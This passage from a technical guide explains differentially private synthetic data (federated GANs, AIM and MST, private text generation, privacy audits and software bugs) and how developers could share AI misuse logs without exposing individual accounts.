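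In *Federated Synthetic Data Generation with Stronger Security Guarantees*, Ghavamipour, Turkmen and colleagues (2023) had the data owners add the noise themselves. In their scheme, PP-FedGAN, each owner trains its discriminator with DP-SGD, then encrypts its generator and discriminator before sending them to the server. The encryption is homomorphic, so the server can average the networks without reading them. The owners then decrypt the average and continue training.

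All the owners use the same decryption key, which they get from a separate key server. They have to trust the key server, and they have to trust one another not to pass the key to the averaging server. If one owner did, the server could read every owner's update. The guarantee for individual records would still hold, because each owner had already added the noise, but the updates could reveal facts about a company as a whole.

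The privacy guarantee applies to individual records, with epsilon ranging from 1.3 to 8.49 and a delta of 0.0001. Ghavamipour and colleagues highlight an Inception Score of 6.9 at an epsilon of 8.49, but the images became visibly less sharp as epsilon fell. With encryption, ten rounds took 2,096 seconds, compared with 261 for a federated GAN with neither noise nor encryption, and the discriminator grew from 0.4 to 708 megabytes.

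| Arrangement | Who adds the noise | Whom an owner must trust | Unit | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DP GANs | Each owner | Nobody else | Record | 4.01 |
| DP-FedProx GAN | The server | The server | Owner's whole contribution | 64.11 |
| PP-FedGAN | Each owner | For records, nobody else; for the whole update, the key server and the other owners | Record | 1.3 to 8.49 |

Whichever arrangement they choose, owners should agree on a common epsilon. Saleem and Fan recommend the smallest that any owner requires. They also point out that an owner who releases as many synthetic records as it has real ones reveals the size of its dataset. To avoid this, the owner can add noise to the count and generate the resulting number of records.

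### Tables: noisy counts in place of GANs

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) cites several recent comparisons in which methods based on marginals consistently beat DP GANs on tabular data, so a new project with this kind of data would not normally start from a GAN. A marginal is a table of counts for one column or a few columns together, such as the number of flagged conversations for each combination of harm category and outcome.

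Marginals suit DP because adding or removing one record changes only one cell of a marginal, and only by one. The owner can protect every cell with the same small amount of noise, however many cells there are. With an epsilon of 1, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which barely changes a count of 2,000 but makes a count of two almost meaningless.

Two methods dominate. MST, which won a 2018 competition run by NIST, chooses a set of strongly related pairs of columns, adds noise to their counts, and fits a statistical model that can generate complete records. AIM chooses the counts one table at a time:

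1. It compares the current model with the real data and picks a marginal that the model gets badly wrong. The choice is random but favours large errors, so it also satisfies DP.
2. It measures that marginal with noise.
3. It refits the model to all the measurements so far and repeats until it has spent the budget.

According to *SoK* (2026), AIM gives more useful data than MST at the same epsilon because it measures the most informative counts first.

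AIM also takes the size of a marginal into account. If each cell receives normal noise with a standard deviation of s, a marginal with n cells has an expected total error of about 0.8 × n × s. Suppose a misuse log has 20 harm categories, 100 countries and five outcomes, and s is 10. Counting conversations by category and outcome gives 100 cells and a total error of about 800 conversations. Counting them by category and country gives 2,000 cells and an error of about 16,000, which is nearly as large as the total count in a log of 20,000 conversations. The second marginal is worth measuring only if the model's current estimate has an even larger error.

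Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, trained four kinds of classifier on synthetic tables and tested them on real records. The next table gives the classifiers' average F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and is at most 1. The diffusion model in the table is a neural network trained with DP-SGD.

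| Dataset | AIM, ε = 0.2 | AIM, ε = 1 | AIM, ε = 5 | Diffusion model, ε = 5 | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Employment | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Bank | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Loan | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

With AIM, an epsilon of 1 barely reduces the data's usefulness on three of the datasets and reduces it moderately on the other two. The diffusion model does badly on all five, and a larger epsilon barely helps it. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) likewise found that a method based on DP-SGD was still weak at an epsilon of 10. Differential privacy therefore no longer has to ruin synthetic versions of ordinary tables, though it still does with some generation methods.

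*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) proposes a method that is easier for an approver to check. The owner chooses a set of counts in advance, adds noise to them and publishes them in a file, which anyone can turn into synthetic rows without using the real data again. In one example from US census data, the number of graduates who work 40 hours a week appears as 762, after the owner has added Laplace noise with a scale of 25. A reviewer can read every number before the file leaves the company, whereas reading the parameters of a neural network would not be useful. At an epsilon of 2 per row, classifiers trained on the synthetic census data had an AUC within 0.02 of that of classifiers trained on a real sample of the same size.

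Methods based on counts need a fixed list of possible values for every column. If the owner copies the list from the real data, a rare value can reveal that somebody in the data had it. Ganev and colleagues point out that some software does this without counting the privacy loss. Their version builds the lists and number ranges with DP and uses 10% of the privacy budget for this. Counts of a few columns can also miss patterns that involve many columns, and the standard benchmarks do not test for these.

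### Text: fine-tuning and Private Evolution

Most misuse logs are text, and a table of counts cannot reproduce the text of a conversation. The main approach for text is DP fine-tuning. The owner takes a large language model pretrained on public text, trains it further on the private texts with DP-SGD, and uses it to generate new ones. The noise does less damage than in a GAN trained from scratch, because the model has already learned the language and has to learn only what is distinctive about the private texts. Ponomareva and colleagues say this gives the best synthetic text when the owner has enough data and computing power.

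A newer method, ACTG, combines fine-tuning with AIM. The owner labels each text with a few attributes, such as topic and style, and uses AIM to make a synthetic table of these attributes. The owner then fine-tunes a language model with DP-SGD to write a text for a given row. AIM determines the proportions of different kinds of text, and the language model only writes them. According to Ganev and colleagues, ACTG outperformed plain DP fine-tuning and Private Evolution in its 2026 evaluation. When they rebuilt it with their more exact accounting, using scientific texts from bioRxiv and a small Gemma model, the synthetic texts were closer to the real ones at the same epsilon.

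Private Evolution generates synthetic text without training a model. A public model writes a batch of candidate texts. The data owner matches each private record to the most similar candidate, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The public model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest noisy counts, and the process repeats for several rounds. The owner needs only ordinary access to the model, whose provider sees the candidates but none of the private texts. To protect whole accounts, the owner has to limit how many matches from each account are counted.

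The method can produce only what the public model can write. If no candidate resembles a new attack technique, the private records that contain it vote for the closest candidate instead, and the technique is missing from the synthetic data. The method has also done less well on tables. Nnona reports that a version tested on New York taxi data did no better than simple methods.

With either method, the guarantee covers only the private data that the owner uses in this procedure, not the public model's original training data. If that training data included a private conversation, the model may repeat it however small epsilon is. An AI developer that starts from its own model should therefore check that the model was not already trained on the logs the guarantee is meant to protect.

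### What an epsilon allows an attacker to do

An approver needs to know what an epsilon of 1 or 8 means for someone attacking the data. Take a membership attack on one record. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of that answer when the record is in the data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance when it is not. The definition of DP then gives

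TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also applies to the outputs for which the attacker answers "not a member", with the two datasets swapped:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Rearranging this gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

The smaller of the two applies. The table shows the results when delta is negligible. The last column is for an attacker who faces equal numbers of members and non-members and only wants to be right as often as possible.

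| Epsilon | Highest TPR at 1% false positives | Highest TPR at 0.1% false positives | Highest accuracy with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An epsilon of 2 looks strong in the second column and weak in the last. An attacker could be right 88% of the time, but would also wrongly identify 12% of non-members as members. That many false positives may make the attack of little use for finding the few people in a log among millions, but it may still be accurate enough for someone who already suspects that a particular customer is in the log.

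These figures are upper limits for any procedure with the stated epsilon and delta, and methods that add normally distributed noise often do much better. Suppose an owner makes one release with noise whose standard deviation equals the largest effect of one record. With a delta of 0.00001, epsilon is about 4.4, and the formula allows a TPR of 80% at 1% false positives. The exact limit for this kind of noise is about 9%. At an epsilon of 8, the exact limit is about 25%, compared with 99.9% from the formula. At an epsilon of 25, the exact limit is about 96%, so very large values guarantee little protection even under the exact calculation.

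Ganev and colleagues use this difference to add less noise. The owner chooses the highest attack success it will accept, rather than an epsilon, and the software uses the exact limit on attacks to calculate how much noise to add. On a standard census dataset, this made the synthetic data 51% more useful by their measure at the same level of risk. An approver who sees an epsilon between about 3 and 10 should also ask for the exact limit on attacks, because the epsilon alone may make a reasonable procedure look far too risky.

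### What the guarantee covers, and what it costs

Unlike an attack test, a differential-privacy guarantee with a small epsilon protects against unknown attacks and attackers with outside knowledge, so a competitor can't get around it by using its own records of the same abusive users. The guarantee also protects every record, including the most unusual one.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If a synthetic log shows that most accounts with a certain writing style are fraudulent, a reader may suspect a customer who writes that way, whether or not that customer is in the log.

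The guarantee also depends on conditions that epsilon does not reflect. The owner must have counted every use of the real data, including preparing columns and choosing settings. The random noise must stay secret, and the software must work correctly. Later releases about the same people also add to the total privacy loss.

DP synthetic data can now preserve common patterns in tables with very little loss of quality, but losing rare content is part of what DP means. Suppose one account used a jailbreak so distinctive that no generator would produce it without having seen it. The jailbreak would have zero chance of appearing in the synthetic log if the account were left out of the source data, so when the account is included, DP limits that chance to at most delta, perhaps one in a million, no matter how good the generator is.

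If several accounts used the same jailbreak, group privacy limits the chance that the synthetic data includes it. With an epsilon of 1 per account and a delta of one in a million, no procedure can have a better than even chance of including the jailbreak unless at least 14 accounts used it. With an epsilon of 8, three accounts could be enough. An owner who wants to share a technique seen only once has to do so outside the synthetic data, for example by having an expert describe it and separately judging what the description reveals.

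Ponomareva and colleagues describe interviews in which researchers and other data specialists feared that the noise would lead them to wrong conclusions. They wanted someone to check the synthetic data against real uses first. The owner can do this before release, but if the check uses the real records and the recipient learns the results, the owner has to count the additional privacy loss.

### The dispute over large epsilons

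Researchers often publish DP models with epsilons far above 10 and disagree about whether such large values are worth anything, but they are worthless as guarantees. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, trained DP GANs with epsilons of 25 and 100, and at either value the limit on an attacker's true-positive rate is practically 100%. They also set delta to one over the number of records, which is large enough to allow a procedure that publishes one random record in full.

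Yet their white-box attack hardly worked on either model. Even at an epsilon of 100, its accuracy was at most 0.109, compared with 0.1 for guessing. Similarly, when Aerni and colleagues attacked photograph classifiers, DP-SGD with an epsilon above 3,000 exposed far fewer planted records than defences without DP. This may be because clipping limits the influence of every record, including the unusual ones that a network would otherwise memorise, and even a little noise obscures the influence that remains. PrivGAN's penalty, by contrast, limits memorising only on average.

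The protection was less complete than the white-box result suggests. On photographs of everyday objects, DP showed no benefit against the Monte Carlo attack, the one that the recipient of a file could actually run. That attack succeeded 63% of the time against the DP GAN with an epsilon of 100 and 62% of the time against an ordinary GAN.

Researchers also disagree about whether differential privacy with a large epsilon is the best practical defence. Mukherjee and colleagues found that privGAN usually gave more useful images of digits and clothing than a DP GAN at the same white-box attack accuracy. Saleem and Fan, who divided the data among several owners, found that privGAN was generally easier to attack than either of their DP methods. Both comparisons rely on a white-box attack that can miss the most exposed records, so the question remains open.

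Differential privacy protects against future attacks when epsilon is small. Saleem and Fan argue that owners should prefer DP because its protection is "future-proof", but their default epsilon of 64.11 is too large for that. If a model trained with that epsilon resists attacks, it is because clipping and noise happen to work against the attacks people have tried. A better attack could succeed without violating the guarantee.

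Some researchers prefer to drop DP when they cannot reach a meaningful epsilon. *Federated Generative Privacy* instead estimates how much a typical record changes the output on average. Its estimates, between 0.0009 and 0.0117, are not epsilons, though they look like very small ones. It approximates the removal of each record by deleting the most similar synthetic records, rather than retraining the model without that record. An average over typical records can also miss the few that a model exposes badly. An approver who sees a very small privacy figure should check that it is an epsilon.

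Clipping and noise can still be worth using when a small epsilon is impractical for the owner, as long as nobody mistakes them for a guarantee. An approver should enter a scheme with an epsilon of 25 or 64 as "attack test" in the table of attackers and secrets, and ask to see the test.

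## Checking that the software keeps its guarantee

A differential-privacy proof applies to an algorithm as its designers specified it, but data owners run a software implementation of that algorithm. One wrong line of code can void the guarantee even if the proof is correct. The error is rarely visible in the output, because synthetic data made with too little noise looks like good synthetic data.

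### Six versions of PATE-GAN

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, tested six public versions of PATE-GAN, the method in which teachers vote on fake records and the owner adds noise to the votes. Members of the team that invented the method wrote three of them. The others came from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and OpenDP, a project that publishes DP software. The researchers set every version to an epsilon of 1, and all six leaked more than that setting allows. They found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs in the code.

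Two versions had no teachers. They trained a single discriminator on all the records for a fixed number of steps and never tracked the privacy loss. One of these, the inventors' first release, also added too little noise because its code used "^" to raise a number to a power, and in Python that symbol means a different operation.

Other versions had teachers but gave them the wrong records. The privacy proof requires each record to reach only one teacher, so Ganev and colleagues ran each version with five teachers and counted the records each received. In one version, an indexing mistake gave all five teachers the last teacher's share and left the rest of the data unused. In another, the teachers drew new records in every round until each had received the whole dataset. The teachers' errors confirmed the indexing mistake. A teacher should at first make fewer errors on its own records than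 the other teachers do, but in that version there was no difference.

The version with the indexing mistake also inverted a noise setting, adding noise of size λ instead of 1/λ. At the code's default of λ = 1 the two are equal, so a test at that setting would have missed the error. At λ = 0.001, the value the researchers used in their tests, the noise is a million times too small.

To check the privacy accounting, Ganev and colleagues ran the versions for 1,000 rounds with the same settings and compared the total privacy loss each one calculated. One version had an indexing bug that made it severely underestimate its privacy loss. Two others left out a logarithm and overestimated theirs about sixfold. Overestimating errs on the safe side. It was the only violation in OpenDP's version, yet that version still leaked far more than an epsilon of 1 allows. The researchers suspect that the published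 privacy analysis of PATE-GAN is itself wrong. It omits a condition from the earlier proof it builds on and confuses a noise parameter with its inverse, and comparing the code with the paper would not reveal these mistakes.

None of the versions matched the usefulness that the inventors reported. The first release fell about 25% short on average, but only 3% short when the researchers gave it the exact number of real records with each label. The code is designed to take these counts, but using them reveals information about the real data that the stated epsilon does not cover. An approver should therefore ask whether the owner's usefulness figures come from the same run as the guarantee.

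Ganev and colleagues reported the faults to the developers in June 2024. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although two of the libraries were each getting more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Where DP-SGD goes wrong

Ponomareva and colleagues warn that DP-SGD's guarantee can fail with packing, which joins several short texts into one training example to save computing time. If the joined texts can influence one another, the usual calculation of the privacy guarantee is no longer correct for each text. Some packing methods also cut a text in two, so that it counts as two records. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend switching packing off when using standard DP software.

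The way the software chooses its batches can also weaken the guarantee. The accounting usually assumes that each record enters a batch independently at random, but most software shuffles the records once and works through them in order. The true epsilon can then be up to four times the stated one.

Some network components also let one record affect how the network processes the others in its batch. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales every record using the batch's average. With such components, clipping each record's gradient no longer limits that record's total influence. An approver can ask the owner about each of these points without reading any code.

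### How an audit works

Reading code catches only the faults that the reader recognises. A privacy audit tests the definition of DP directly, by running the system with and without one unit of data and measuring how well an attacker can tell the difference. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Choose two datasets that differ in one unit, such as one record or one account.
2. Run the whole system many times on each dataset, with new random noise every time.
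3. Give the attacker some of the outputs with the right answers, to learn from and to settle on a rule for guessing.
4. Let the attacker guess, for each remaining output, whether the extra unit was in the data.
5. Compute a lower confidence limit for the true-positive rate (TPR) and an upper one for the false-positive rate (FPR).
6. Convert these limits into a lower bound on epsilon.

The conversion rearranges the limit that DP places on any attacker, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, into

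ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the claimed guarantee for a bank's software is an epsilon of 1 with a negligible delta. The auditor tests the attacker on 1,000 runs with a certain client's signatures and 1,000 without them. The attacker answers "in the data" for 300 of the runs with the signatures and none of the runs without them.

The observed false-positive rate is zero, which would make epsilon infinite, but 1,000 runs can't show that the true rate is exactly zero. The standard method, called Clopper–Pearson, gives an upper limit of 0.37% for the false-positive rate and a lower limit of 27.2% for the true-positive rate. Both limits hold together with 95% confidence, so

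ε ≥ ln(0.272 / 0.0037) ≈ 4.3

The bank's claim is false. With an epsilon of 1, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.37% could identify the client in at most 1% of the runs. (Setting each limit at 95% separately would give a bound of 4.5, but the auditor could then be only 90% confident in the pair.)

A clean audit is weak evidence that the software keeps its guarantee. If an attacker guessed right in all 2,000 runs, the same calculation would show only that epsilon is at least ln(0.9963 / 0.0037), or about 5.6 (5.8 with the looser limits). This audit therefore could not refute a claimed epsilon of 8, even if the software published the client's signature every time. A perfect attacker would need about 11,000 runs on each dataset to show that epsilon is at least 8, and about 81,000 to show that it is at least 10.

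A low result can also mean that the auditor chose a weak attack or a pair of datasets that reveals little. The true epsilon is the worst case over all pairs of datasets, all attacks and all cut-offs for guessing, and an auditor can try only a few. Auditors therefore often use extreme datasets. In one test, Ganev and colleagues compared four identical records, each (0, 0, 0), with the same four plus (1, 1, 1). The guarantee covers even datasets like these that nobody would want to share, so a violation there still counts.

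Their other test used the medical records of 858 women screened for cervical cancer. They picked 64 unusual patients, made trial attacks on each, and chose the most exposed one as the target. The attacker saw only the synthetic data and looked at simple statistics such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. All six versions of PATE-GAN exceeded an epsilon of 1 in both tests. The result on the medical records is more worrying for an approver, because the target was a real patient and the attacker had only the access that a recipient of the file would have. Producing this evidence required training 24,000 models.

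### Why privGAN's attack scores are not an audit

The conversion formula can also turn ordinary attack scores into a number that looks like an epsilon. Mukherjee and colleagues' white-box attack on an ordinary GAN trained on digits had an accuracy of 0.467, with members making up a tenth of the pool. In a pool of 10,000 records, the attacker names 1,000 as members, 467 of them correctly. Since the pool has 1,000 members, the true-positive rate is 46.7%. The other 533 are among the 9,000 non-members, so the false-positive rate is 5.9%. The formula gives ln(0.467 / 0.059), or about 2.1. For privGAN's score of 0.12, it gives about 0.2.

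The attack score is an average over many records, but DP has to protect each one, so the epsilon of 0.2 calculated from the score is not a guarantee, though it would be an excellent one. The "name and shame" defence, which fully exposes one chosen person, had an accuracy of 0.1008 in the same kind of test. The formula converts that to an epsilon of about 0.009, although the defence's true epsilon is infinite.

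The test also compares some records with other records, whereas an audit compares runs with and without the same record. The attacker's guesses about 1,000 records all come from one trained model, so they are not 1,000 independent experiments and the confidence limits above would not apply. The converted figure is informative only when it is high. A score equivalent to 2.1 is a sign that the ordinary GAN leaks a good deal even on average, but 0.2 is little evidence of what privGAN might reveal about any particular client.

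### Audits of methods for tables

When software works as intended, a good audit measures a leak just below the theoretical limit. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) measured leaks very close to that limit for the two leading methods for tables. They trained 10,000 models at an epsilon of 1, half on ten identical records and half on the same ten plus one that differed in every column. The attacker saw a synthetic file of 50 records and the noisy counts the software had used to make it.

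They measured the leak with a number called mu (μ) instead of epsilon. μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of two bell curves of the same width. For the attacker, telling whether the extra record was in the data is at least as hard as telling which curve a single random number came from. The theoretical limit was a μ of 0.45, and the attack reached 0.43. If the record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, these values correspond to guessing right 58.9% and 58.5% of the time.

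An audit whose measured value is this close to the limit can detect small faults. In this set-up, μ is inversely proportional to the amount of noise, so if the software had added 10% too little noise, the measured value would have been about 0.48, above the limit. Earlier audits of these methods at an epsilon of 1 had measured no leak. Ganev and colleagues attribute this to unstable cut-offs, which looked best on the runs used to choose them but failed on new ones.

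The audit covered a simplified version of the software, which counted only single columns and skipped the step in which AIM chooses what to count. The audit used a delta of 0.01, which is much larger than an owner would normally accept. The lower bound is a Bayesian estimate. Such estimates are often closer to the true value than Clopper–Pearson limits but do not come with the same assurance.

In their work on end-to-end accounting, Ganev and colleagues audited a complete variant of AIM, including its choice of counts. They again used 10,000 runs and measured a μ of 0.50 against a limit of 0.53. The audit started from prepared tables, so it didn't test the code that lists each column's possible values and sets its range. Four of the six PATE-GAN versions broke their guarantee at that stage by reading the ranges from the real data. An owner should therefore audit everything from the raw records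 to the finished file.

### An audit of Private Evolution

Private Evolution uses private texts to vote for the most similar texts in a public list, and releases only noisy vote counts. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited a federated version in which many users vote on a list sent by a central server. The guarantee covers everything from one user, and in this set-up it capped epsilon at 1.695 for one round of voting.

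The attacker in this audit is the server, which follows the rules but chooses what goes on the list of candidate texts. Aketi and colleagues replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes meant to attract the votes of one known test user, then examined the probes' noisy vote counts. They compared eight variants of the attack on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and on tweets. They tested each variant on five users, running a million trials with the user in the pool and a million without.

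With the list unchanged, the audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.27 for the reviews and 0.25 for the tweets. Exact copies of the test user's texts raised these bounds to about 0.37 and 0.36, and carefully chosen paraphrases raised them to 0.56 and 0.68. The highest bounds, 1.11 and 1.09, came from artificial users whose texts were random strings of characters.

A million trials on each side could have revealed an epsilon of up to about 12, so a lack of trials does not explain the gap below 1.695. The users differ in how well they blend in with the others. Many people write similar reviews, and their votes help hide any one reviewer, but nobody else votes for a random string. In a misuse log, an account that sent long strings of gibberish to confuse a model could be almost as exposed as the artificial users.

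The strongest attack detected only about two-thirds of the privacy loss that the guarantee allows, so this audit, unlike those of MST and AIM, could miss a moderate fault in the software.

### Audits of synthetic text

Training a language model thousands of times would cost too much, so auditors of synthetic text usually use many canaries in a single training run. They plant a random half in the data and hold out the rest for comparison. If the guarantee covers whole accounts with up to b conversations each, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend planting each canary at least b times, to imitate the account with the most influence.

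A very strange canary usually leaves the strongest trace in a model, but the model will rarely write anything like it, so an auditor who sees only the synthetic text may miss it. Meeus and colleagues (2025) therefore designed canaries that begin like ordinary records and end in an unlikely way. More natural canaries, such as a plausible name and address, also do less damage to the model and are more convincing to people outside the field.

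*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit synthetic text without canaries. The owner randomly splits the real records into two halves and makes synthetic text from only one. The auditor then searches the synthetic text for rare details from either half, such as one person's phone number, a distinctive run of 11 to 20 words, or a record with an unusual meaning.

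Matches with the unused half cannot be leaks from the training records, so an owner who counted every match would overstate the leak. Amin and colleagues call these matches "phantom disclosures", and they are surprisingly common. One model, fine-tuned without DP on financial texts with invented personal details, reproduced 763 of those details, but 271 of them belonged to people in the unused half. Phone numbers, for example, follow patterns, so a generator can produce a real one by chance.

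An excess of matches with the used half gives a lower bound on epsilon. If the generator satisfies DP with a negligible delta, that half's average share of the matches is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 50% at an epsilon of zero and 73% at an epsilon of 1. In one test, a language model rewrote a collection of postings, and 116 of the 121 personal details that matched came from the used half. Allowing for chance, the average share is at least 83.6%, so epsilon is at least ln(0.836 / 0.164), or about 1.6.

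People often rewrite records, as in that test, to make them "safe". Amin and colleagues asked a Gemini model to rewrite each record without copying sentences or including personal information. When they compared the meanings of the real and synthetic texts, they got a lower bound of 5.28 for comments by *New York Times* readers and 5.01 for tweets. The rewrite of one reader's comment about Colombian football clubs owned by drug traffickers used different words but named the same three clubs.

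For comparison, they ran Meeus and colleagues' canary audit, which gave only 0.09 for the comments and 0.16 for the tweets. That audit relies on shared sequences of words, which rewriting breaks up. An owner who used it would have concluded that the rewritten texts were almost perfectly private.

The two kinds of audit disagreed in the other direction for models fine-tuned with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 10. Amin and colleagues' tests detected no leak on any of three datasets. On the financial texts, for example, 15 matching personal details came from the used half and 11 from the unused half. The canary audit detected a weak signal on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.56 where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was no lower for this model than for the one trained on the same data without DP. The signal does not refute the guarantee, because an epsilon of 10 allows a much stronger one, but an approver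 who saw only Amin and colleagues' tests would have believed that nothing leaked.

The table compares the audits. For Private Evolution it gives the higher of the results on the two datasets.

| What the auditors tested | What the attacker saw | Theoretical limit | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST and AIM, single columns only | Synthetic data and internal noisy counts | μ = 0.45 | μ = 0.43 |
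| Complete variant of AIM | Synthetic data, internal measurements or both | μ = 0.53 | μ = 0.50 |
| Private Evolution, natural text | Noisy vote counts | ε = 1.695 | ε = 0.68 |
| Private Evolution, random strings | Noisy vote counts | ε = 1.695 | ε = 1.11 |
| Text from a model trained with DP-SGD | Synthetic text | ε = 10 | ε = 0 |
| Rewritten *New York Times* comments | Synthetic text | None | ε = 5.28 |

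### Auditing the model or only the data

An owner who plans to release only a file of synthetic data has to decide whether the auditor should attack the file or the model that generated it. The file is made from the model without using the real records again, so anything that leaks through the file also leaks through the model. A violation found in the file therefore shows that the model breaks its guarantee too. But an attack on the file may find no violation even when the model would reveal a great deal to someone who could query it.

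An audit of one generated file applies only to that file, whereas a model audit covers all files later generated from that model. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend auditing the model if it can pass a strict test and still produce good data. They also advise generating the data directly from the audited model, since further training can change what it reveals, even when the new training data are public. If canaries make the model noticeably worse, the owner can train a second model in the same way without them and release data from that one.

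Auditing the file has advantages too. It tests what the recipient will have, and it works for any method of generating the data, including rewriting, which trains no model on the private records. But methods for auditing synthetic text this way are still at an early stage, as the disagreement between the two audits shows.

White-box access brings an audit closer to the true epsilon because the auditor can look at the point where the software adds noise. The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step. Someone with only the synthetic file sees just a sample of the final model's output, and the randomness in that sample hides part of what leaked. An auditor with only the file might therefore detect nothing even if the code added half the noise it should. The audit of MST and AIM removed much of this randomness by using the internal noisy counts.

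With DP, the evidence of privacy is the proof, and an auditor uses white-box attacks to check whether the proof describes the software. The designers of privGAN instead offered failed white-box attacks as their evidence, so a better attack could invalidate it. A successful attack on DP software can refute the guarantee, but no number of failed ones can establish it. An audit gives a lower bound on epsilon, while an approver needs an upper bound.

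If an owner offers an "audited epsilon" of 0.4 without a proof, the approver should treat it as the result of an attack test. The figure may still be useful. Ponomareva and colleagues strongly encourage audits when epsilon is large, because a guarantee with an epsilon of 10 gives almost no information about the practical risk. They also cite research in which models with the same epsilon and delta, but different training settings, leaked quite different amounts. An audit can detect such differences, but only for the attacks the auditor tries.

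### Fixing the audit in advance

An auditor chooses the datasets, canaries, attacks, cut-offs and confidence level, and these choices can bias the result. An owner could commission ten audits and show the approver only the most favourable one. Audits can also wrongly fail sound software. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Aketi and colleagues chose their eight attacks before the test. For each attack, they divided the permitted error among the five test users, but they did not correct for running eight attacks.

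*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for checking something different, whether a synthetic table is useful enough for a stated purpose. The owner sets aside some real records for the audit. Before anyone opens them, the owner finalizes the synthetic files, the analyses, the acceptable error for each analysis and the schedule. The owner also records a hash of the plan, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the plan later. The audit must include a negative control, a synthetic file so poor that a working audit has to reject it.

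Machine-learning generators at their default settings passed this procedure in only one of 18 attempts in the first round, and none of 12 synthetic tables passed in the second. The procedure tested usefulness, not privacy, but a privacy auditor could commit to a plan in the same way. A suitable control would be a copy of the owner's software with the noise switched off, and the attacks would have to detect the missing protection.

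Outsiders cannot confirm that Opoku and Banahene's plan came before the audits, because they kept their hashes in a local file and gave them a public timestamp only afterward. An owner could avoid this problem by sending the hash to the recipient before the audit starts.

The owner also has to limit how often anyone queries the records set aside for the audit. Opoku and Banahene show that someone with unrestricted queries can reconstruct those records, in one case with about half as many queries as there are records.

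Audit software can be wrong too. Opoku and Banahene had to correct an earlier release of their own because one statistical penalty was a quarter of the correct size, which made the results look more precise than they were. An approver should therefore ask for the audit's code and raw counts as well as its conclusion, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

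## Applying both kinds of evidence to logs of AI misuse

An entry in a misuse log might contain the user's messages, the model's answers, the harm category that a filter assigned, the developer's response (a refusal, a warning or a ban) and account details such as an email address. Another developer could use such entries to learn about new attack patterns, train its own filters, or find accounts that belong to the same campaign. A synthetic log with DP serves some of these purposes much better than others.

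A synthetic log cannot help the recipient find specific accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic found the network by looking at patterns across many conversations, and banned it. A synthetic log could show that such networks exist and roughly how they behave, but its accounts are invented, so the recipient cannot look them up among its own customers. To block the same people, the recipient needs real email addresses or payment details, which a synthetic log must not contain. If a proposal gives blocking them as a reason for the exchange, the approver should ask for a separate agreement about real identifiers.

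Attack patterns are also difficult because DP tends to hide a jailbreak that only five people use, which may be new to every other developer. A jailbreak that thousands of people use is probably in every developer's log already.

### How many users a pattern needs

Suppose a developer wants to publish a list of the jailbreak techniques in its log, with the number of accounts that used each one. Each account counts towards only one technique, and the developer wants an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million for each account. It adds Laplace noise to each count, which hides whether five or six accounts used a technique. But a technique's name on the list would still show that somebody used it, so the developer publishes only the techniques whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T.

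At this epsilon, the chance that the noise exceeds a positive number x is ½ × e^(−x). A technique that only one account used should get onto the list with a probability of at most delta, so

½ × e^(−(T − 1)) ≤ 0.000001, which gives T ≥ 1 + ln(500,000) ≈ 14.1

A technique from five accounts is listed only if the noise exceeds 9.1, which happens about once in 18,000 releases. A technique from 50 accounts is almost always listed. The table gives the chance of publication for other values of epsilon, with delta still at one in a million.

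| Epsilon | Threshold | Used by 5 accounts | Used by 10 | Used by 15 | Used by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.2 | 0.0007% | 0.009% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 14.1 | 0.005% | 0.8% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

No other method would do much better, because group privacy sets almost the same limit for any procedure. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different noise for the same kind of list, and its formula also gives a threshold of 14.

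The limit of one technique per account also matters because persistent attackers try many techniques. If each account could count towards five techniques, the developer would have to divide the same epsilon and delta among the five, and the threshold would rise to about 75 accounts.

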